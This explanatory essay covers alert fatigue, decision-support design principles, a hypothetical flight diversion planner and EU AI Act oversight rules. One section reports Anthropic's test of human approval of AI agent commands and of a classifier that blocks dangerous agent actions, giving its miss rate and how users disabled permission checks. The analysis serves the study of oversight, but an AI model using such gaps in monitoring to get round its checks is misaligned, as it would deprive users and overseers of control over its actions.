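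To separate the explanations properly, an experiment would have to vary the number of alerts and their accuracy independently, which none of these studies did. One group might receive 10 alerts per shift with 5 right, another 40 with 20 right, and another 40 with 5 right. If the number of alerts matters, people should respond to a smaller share of them when they get 40 than when they get 10, even if half are right in both cases. If people are discounting alerts based on accuracy, their response rate should fall only when accuracy does.

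### Who sets the threshold

The sepsis results show why it works badly for a software vendor to set one threshold for all its customers. A threshold of 14 in Michigan detected the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. A vendor may also prefer a low threshold because a missed case looks like a failure of its product, while the hospital's staff deal with the false alerts. Hospitals can choose a threshold from local data if they have the staff to test it.

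Users know best which alerts interrupt them needlessly, but they usually get only crude controls. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about blood pressure in kidney patients that physicians could postpone until the next visit. They postponed it 14.6 percent of the time and overrode it 59.6 percent. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that some hospital staff have deliberately disabled or avoided alarms from wearable monitors after earlier ones exhausted them. If a nurse can only switch an alarm off, not make it slightly less sensitive, the patient is at risk of a real problem going unnoticed.

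Some hospital software lets physicians decide when to see medication messages. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* describes a system that displays certain messages only after the physician presses a check button. This prevents interruptions, but the messages are no longer alerts, and a physician who sees no reason to check will miss them.

Changing the threshold can't fix an alert that appears at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts physicians to verify a new patient's home medications. The alert also appears when physicians open the medication list before the pharmacist has finished with it, when they can't yet verify the medications.

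### Approval requests from AI agents

Language-model agents have brought the same problem to programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it used to request approval by default before every command and file change. An approval request is safer than a medication warning in one respect, because the agent waits for an answer, but users may approve out of habit.

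Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93 percent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

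Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Either fatigue or discounting could explain this decline. By a standard rule, someone who started with no idea of the risk and then saw 50 harmless requests would estimate a 1 in 52 chance that the next is dangerous. Even at those odds, it would be worth spending a few seconds reading a command that could delete a company's database.

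Anthropic also tested *auto mode*, in which a separate classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). Testers caught six of the commands it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic, which sells the product, published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked. Comparing detectors requires that number too, because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

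Many users had already silenced approval requests. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, so the developer now sets the threshold for interruption that these users had effectively removed. After auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to requesting approval.

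Users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its individual requests. Plans are easier to compare with what the user wanted, and there are fewer of them to read. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one. Anthropic reports no test with dangerous steps planted in plans.

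## Design principles and how they apply to one interface

The designer of a decision-support interface has to choose when it interrupts the user, which settings it locks and whether it proposes an answer at all. Researchers have published principles for these choices since the early 1990s. Some of these principles conflict when a designer applies them all to one flight planner, even though most sound sensible separately.

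### Making the important facts hard to miss

After their 1994 experiment, Layton and colleagues warned designers against simply adding data. Some pilots had missed the winds or apparently mistaken the forecast map for the current one, and some could not read the wind's strength or direction from the chart. They therefore recommended choosing the data carefully, combining data that serve the same goal (such as precipitation and turbulence at each altitude), and using more than a small label to make it very obvious whether a map shows current or forecast weather.

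They also suggested ways for the computer to help with the search while the pilot still draws the route. For instance, the pilot could set a turbulence limit and have the map dim every airway that exceeds it. If the computer does propose routes, they wanted it to show the best one of each class and to keep the tools for asking "what if". They wanted to keep those tools because pilots given the same facts about the storm near Dallas reasonably preferred different routes, so no single proposal could suit everyone.

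Microsoft's guidelines give similar advice for a much wider range of products. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research papers into 18. At the start, a product should make clear what it can do and how often it may be wrong. When it is wrong, users should be able to dismiss it, correct it and find out why it acted as it did. Over time, it should adapt cautiously and show how a user's actions will affect its later behavior.

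To test the guidelines, 49 design practitioners looked for examples and violations of them in 20 popular products, including music recommenders and activity trackers. The test showed that the guidelines were relevant to many products, but it did not show that following them leads to better decisions. The team had already dropped two guidelines, one on telling users when to take control and one on falling back to a human, after finding few examples of either. It treated both as cases of a broader guideline about doing less when the system is in doubt. Merging them loses little in a music app, but in a cockpit the handover to the pilot needs to be designed separately.

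### Restricting users and guiding them

A designer can influence how people decide by removing options or by steering people among them. Silver (1990) called the first *system restrictiveness* and the second *decisional guidance*. *On the Design Features of Decision Support Systems* (Silver, 2008) defines restrictiveness as how a system limits its users to a subset of all possible ways of deciding, and guidance as how it enlightens, sways or directs them as they choose and use its functions. For example, a planner that accepts any airport but highlights three is less restrictive and gives more guidance than one that accepts only airports on its list.

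Silver (1991) pointed out in *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support* that designers can also guide people by accident. An alphabetical list of airports may steer a hurried pilot toward Albuquerque because it is near the top. A designer who adds no deliberate guidance therefore accepts whatever influence the layout has.

Neither restricting users nor advising them works reliably. In *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues tested a ban on the small, unhelpful changes that company forecasters make, using forecasts for products with sales promotions. The ban prevented some unnecessary changes, but it also deterred useful ones and encouraged people to make others too large, which reduced accuracy. Another group was advised to adjust forecasts only in promotion periods. The advice encouraged better use of the system, but people often ignored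 it, and accuracy did not improve. Surprisingly, users found the advice less acceptable than the ban.

Guidance worked better with beginners in Parkes (2010), *Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance*. In this experiment, 122 people with little or no experience of insolvency decided whether a failing company should close or continue trading. The program asked them questions about the company and then recommended one or the other. One version added definitions (*informative guidance*). Another used people's answers to narrow questions to propose answers to intermediate ones, such as whether the insolvency practitioner would get paid (*suggestive guidance*). Suggestive guidance helped people obtain recommendations that matched expert opinion, and adopting those recommendations improved their decisions. However, everyone worked on the same case, and all three experts had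 said the company should close, so any feature that pushed people toward closing it would have looked helpful.

### When the computer should act, ask or wait

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for programs in which either the user or the computer may take the next step. Its example is LookOut, which read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it waited, asked whether to help, or opened the calendar, since even useful help is a nuisance if the user doesn't want it. If it couldn't identify the exact time of a meeting, it displayed the most relevant week instead of guessing an hour. Horvitz preferred a program to do less but do it correctly, because the user then has less to undo.

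His rule for acting compares expected benefits and costs. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the help, *B* the benefit of giving help that the user wants, and *C* the cost of giving help that the user doesn't want. Acting is better than waiting when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose a planner can open a list of airports by itself, with an illustrative benefit of 6 if the pilot wants the list and a harm of 2 if not. The planner should open the list when the probability that the pilot wants it is above 25 percent. If the pilot is busy landing and the harm of an unwanted list is 18, the threshold rises to 75 percent.

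The rule doesn't account for the list's quality, since *p* measures only whether the pilot wants it. An early proposal can also narrow the pilot's thinking. If that reduces the benefit from 6 to 2, the threshold for an unoccupied pilot rises from 25 to 50 percent.

### Where the principles conflict

In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) is more reluctant to let the computer propose answers. Koon offers six principles for tools that support human reasoning, based on earlier research and argument rather than a new experiment.

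| A tool should be | Meaning | Koon's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ergonomic | It fits people's limited memory and their mix of intuition and analysis | People can hold only a few things in mind at once |
| Pre-conclusive | It helps with the reasoning and leaves the conclusion to the user | Explaining a recommendation doesn't necessarily help people understand or control the reasoning |
| Directable | The user decides where, when and how the computer contributes | Engineers can't anticipate every complication |
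| Exploratory | The user can vary factors and compare outcomes | People learn about the problem and about the tool's limits |
| Enhancing | It improves how people reason, perhaps permanently | People seldom apply general training in reasoning to the task in front of them |
| Integrated | User and computer work on the same task and improve each other's work | Which of them is better at a task depends on the situation |

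Directable and exploratory tools give users more control but also more to do. Koon replies that directing the computer saves attention, because users can take it straight to the point they are considering. That is plausible for an analyst with plenty of time, but less so for a pilot with a sick passenger. A designer can reduce this conflict by making the most valuable check very easy. This follows the reasoning of *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection*, which attributes the influence of decision aids to how they change the effort involved. A pilot is more likely to test a route against a shift in the storm if doing so takes one button press rather than a new forecast file.

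Early help conflicts with independent judgement. Under Horvitz's rule, the system should act as soon as the expected benefit is large enough, while Koon would rather the computer not recommend an answer at all. They had different tasks in mind. When LookOut opened the wrong week, the user could see the mistake and switch to another, but a pilot may not notice that a proposed route depends on a doubtful forecast. The timing of help should therefore depend on how easily users can notice and undo a bad proposal, and on how much harm a delay would do.

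Flexibility conflicts with protection from error. A locked setting prevents the mistakes its designer foresaw, but it also blocks the right action in an unforeseen case. One compromise is to lock the formula and let users edit its inputs. A pilot shouldn't be able to change the formula for how much runway the aircraft needs, but should be able to correct the runway length or the aircraft's weight if the database is wrong.

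Guidelines can conflict even within a single set. Microsoft's guidelines recommend both learning from users' behavior and adapting cautiously. If a planner stops listing small airports because it has learned that a pilot usually picks large ones, the pilot may never find out that a small one was better.

### A redesigned diversion planner

Nobody has built or tested the planner below, and all its numbers are illustrative. It combines the quiet hints from the 2024 diversion study with the 1994 proposal for showing the best option of each class.

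| Function and timing | What the computer does | What the pilot can change | Failure it guards against | Failure it invites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alerting, throughout the flight | Marks airports that become unusable, and chimes only if the pilot's backup airport does | Which other changes set off the chime | The backup closes and nobody notices | The pilot stops checking airports |
| Evaluating, during normal flight | Lists facts for and against the backup the pilot has entered | The backup, at any time | An emergency begins and the pilot has no plan | The pilot defends the backup when another airport is better |
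| Generating, once the pilot enters the type of emergency | Shows the best airport by each of three standards, next to the backup | The standards, and any airport the pilot wants to add | All the options share one weakness | The pilot considers only the listed airports |
| Modifying, whenever options are on the screen | Recalculates within two seconds and marks what changed | Facts, safety margins and the storm's position | The options rest on old data | The pilot enters a wrong fact, or adjusts settings until a favorite wins |
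| Selecting, when the pilot decides | Loads the route after the pilot confirms it | The choice of airport, on the list or not | An unwanted route takes effect | The pilot rejects a good option on a hunch |

The adjustable chime comes from an early outline of the flight planner. Smith, Layton and McCoy, in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*, asked whether pilots should be able to set alarms for the computer to monitor. A pilot might ask for a chime if the crosswind at the backup airport exceeds 25 knots.

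Suppose a pilot has entered an airport called Alder as the backup, and a passenger then develops chest pain. The pilot selects "medical emergency", and the planner shows three airports. Alder is both the backup and the closest airport, so it appears only once.

| Airport | Why it is listed | Flight | Drive to hospital | Total | If the storm moves 30 miles east |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
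| Alder | Shortest flight; the pilot's backup | 18 min | 45 min | 63 min | Closed |
| Birch | Soonest at a hospital | 25 min | 15 min | 40 min | Strong crosswind |
| Cedar | Least affected by weather | 38 min | 20 min | 58 min | Open |

A planner that ranked airports by flying time would put Alder first, although the patient would reach a hospital later from there than from either of the other two. Using three standards exposes that difference. The pilot presses a single button to see the last column, which shows the dependence on the forecast, something the 1994 screens did not show.

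The pilot still has to choose between Birch, which gets the patient to a hospital 18 minutes sooner, and Cedar, where a landing is more certain. If the crosswind prevents a landing at Birch, the flight to Cedar takes another 30 minutes and the patient reaches a hospital after 75 minutes. Birch is faster on average unless the chance of failing to land there is above about 51 percent. The planner can calculate that figure, but the average isn't enough to decide by if a 75-minute delay could be fatal or the fuel is low. The pilot might also know of an airfield with a hospital next to it and add it to the comparison.

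These options appear as soon as the pilot enters the type of emergency, because the pilot has already considered a backup and has something to compare them with. For a fire on board, the planner would display only the nearest usable airport at first. This encourages overreliance, but a few minutes of independent thought could kill more people than a poor choice of airport. If the pilot hasn't entered the type of emergency, the planner only highlights the airports within reach, in line with Horvitz's preference for doing less.

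In normal flight, the planner blocks weather margins below the airline's minimum, but in an emergency it allows them after a confirmation. A rigid block can delay urgent action, as happened in the hospital trial of near-hard stops. Allowing a lower margin removes a protection when stress makes mistakes more likely, so the planner keeps the reduced margin on the screen in red and offers an undo button.

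Every weather figure shows its age, forecast maps have a thick striped border, and missing information appears as "unknown" instead of a blank. New data update the figures immediately but don't reorder the airports, so a pilot reaching for Birch doesn't select Cedar. The airline's dispatcher on the ground can view the same options and note a preference before seeing the pilot's. Layton and colleagues suggested a similar cross-check, with the crew and dispatcher examining each other's routes.

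### How to test the planner

A test in which the computer is always right can't reveal overreliance. The designers could give pilots twelve emergencies and plant a different fault in each of four: an old runway report, a forecast that turns out wrong, a missing airport and a misread safety margin. They should vary the order, because pilots who have just seen several faults will be more suspicious. One comparison group should get the same facts with no proposed airports, and another should get them with a ranked recommendation.

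The researchers then need to count the two kinds of error separately. The invented results below assume that pilots who reject a bad option find a good airport, and that pilots who reject a good option choose a worse one.

| Version | Accepted a bad option | Rejected a good option | Right in the test (4 of 12 faulty) | Right in service (2% faulty) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked recommendation | 70% | 10% | 70% | 88.8% |
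| Redesigned planner | 40% | 20% | 73% | 79.6% |

The redesigned planner does better in the test only because so many of the test cases are faulty. In 1,000 real diversions, it would prevent 6 bad choices in the 20 faulty cases but cause 98 additional ones in the other 980. An airline should prefer it only if accepting a bad option is, on average, more than about 16 times as harmful as passing over a good one. The airline could not have worked this out from a single accuracy figure from the test.

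Designers also can't tell from outcomes what to fix. A pilot who accepts an airport because of an old runway report may have overlooked the report's age, or seen it and considered it recent enough. Displaying the age more prominently might help only if the pilot overlooked it. Smith and colleagues planned from the beginning to record every action in their testbed for replay, which lets researchers see what each pilot opened and changed. Asking pilots to think aloud can reveal why.

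In another helpful method, Parkes had people decide first without the program and then again with it. The change in each person's answer shows the program's influence more directly than a comparison of group averages does. Because people may defend their first answer, the planner's designers should use this method with a separate group to avoid changing the behavior they want to measure in the others.

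Before the test, the designers should write down for each emergency what pilots might look at, in what order, and how that could lead them to a bad choice. Layton and colleagues recommended making scenario-specific predictions of this kind. Designers can only plant faults they have thought of, so pilots from outside the team should contribute some of the scenarios.

### Would an accept-or-reject button satisfy the EU AI Act?

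The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Aviation has its own safety rules, so the requirement may not apply directly to a diversion planner, but the Act covers high-risk uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

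Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use, with suitable interface tools. This oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists data governance, transparency, accuracy and cybersecurity among the subjects of those requirements.

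Suppose an asylum office uses a program that displays "reject the claim" with two buttons, "accept" and "decline". The table compares this screen with what Article 14 says overseers must be able to do.

| Overseers must be able to | What the two buttons provide |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Nothing |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (*automation bias*) | Nothing, though training or a notice might |
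| Interpret the output correctly | Little, because the screen gives no grounds |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to disregard it; overriding also needs a way to enter another decision, and reversing needs a way to undo an accepted one |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Probably enough, if nothing happens until the official accepts |

The buttons alone would therefore not satisfy Article 14. A provider could argue that adding a manual and a training course would be enough, because the article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate" and lets the provider leave some measures to the organization that uses the system (the *deployer*). But the word "effectively" in the article suggests that these additions would not be enough. Officials who have the manual but no time or information to question an answer could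 decline it, but would seldom have grounds to.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) identifies another weakness in Article 14, which requires providers to make awareness of automation bias possible but doesn't directly require anyone to reduce it. Awareness may not help much if the screen doesn't show the main danger, as in the 1994 flight planner. The bias also occurs in the deployer's workplace, where the provider has limited influence. The Act separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

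Enforcement will also be difficult, because to prove that an official relied too much on the program, an authority would usually need to know the right decision, and for many decisions nobody can establish that. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for applying the Act refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, and hold providers and deployers accountable. A standard could, for example, require the kind of test described above, with errors planted in cases where the right answer is known.

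Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm any identification made by a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers who consider this disproportionate for police, migration, border or asylum authorities can exempt them. As with AIDA's overlapping checks, the second person adds little if both tend to make the same mistakes, so the interface should hide the first answer until the second person has entered theirs.
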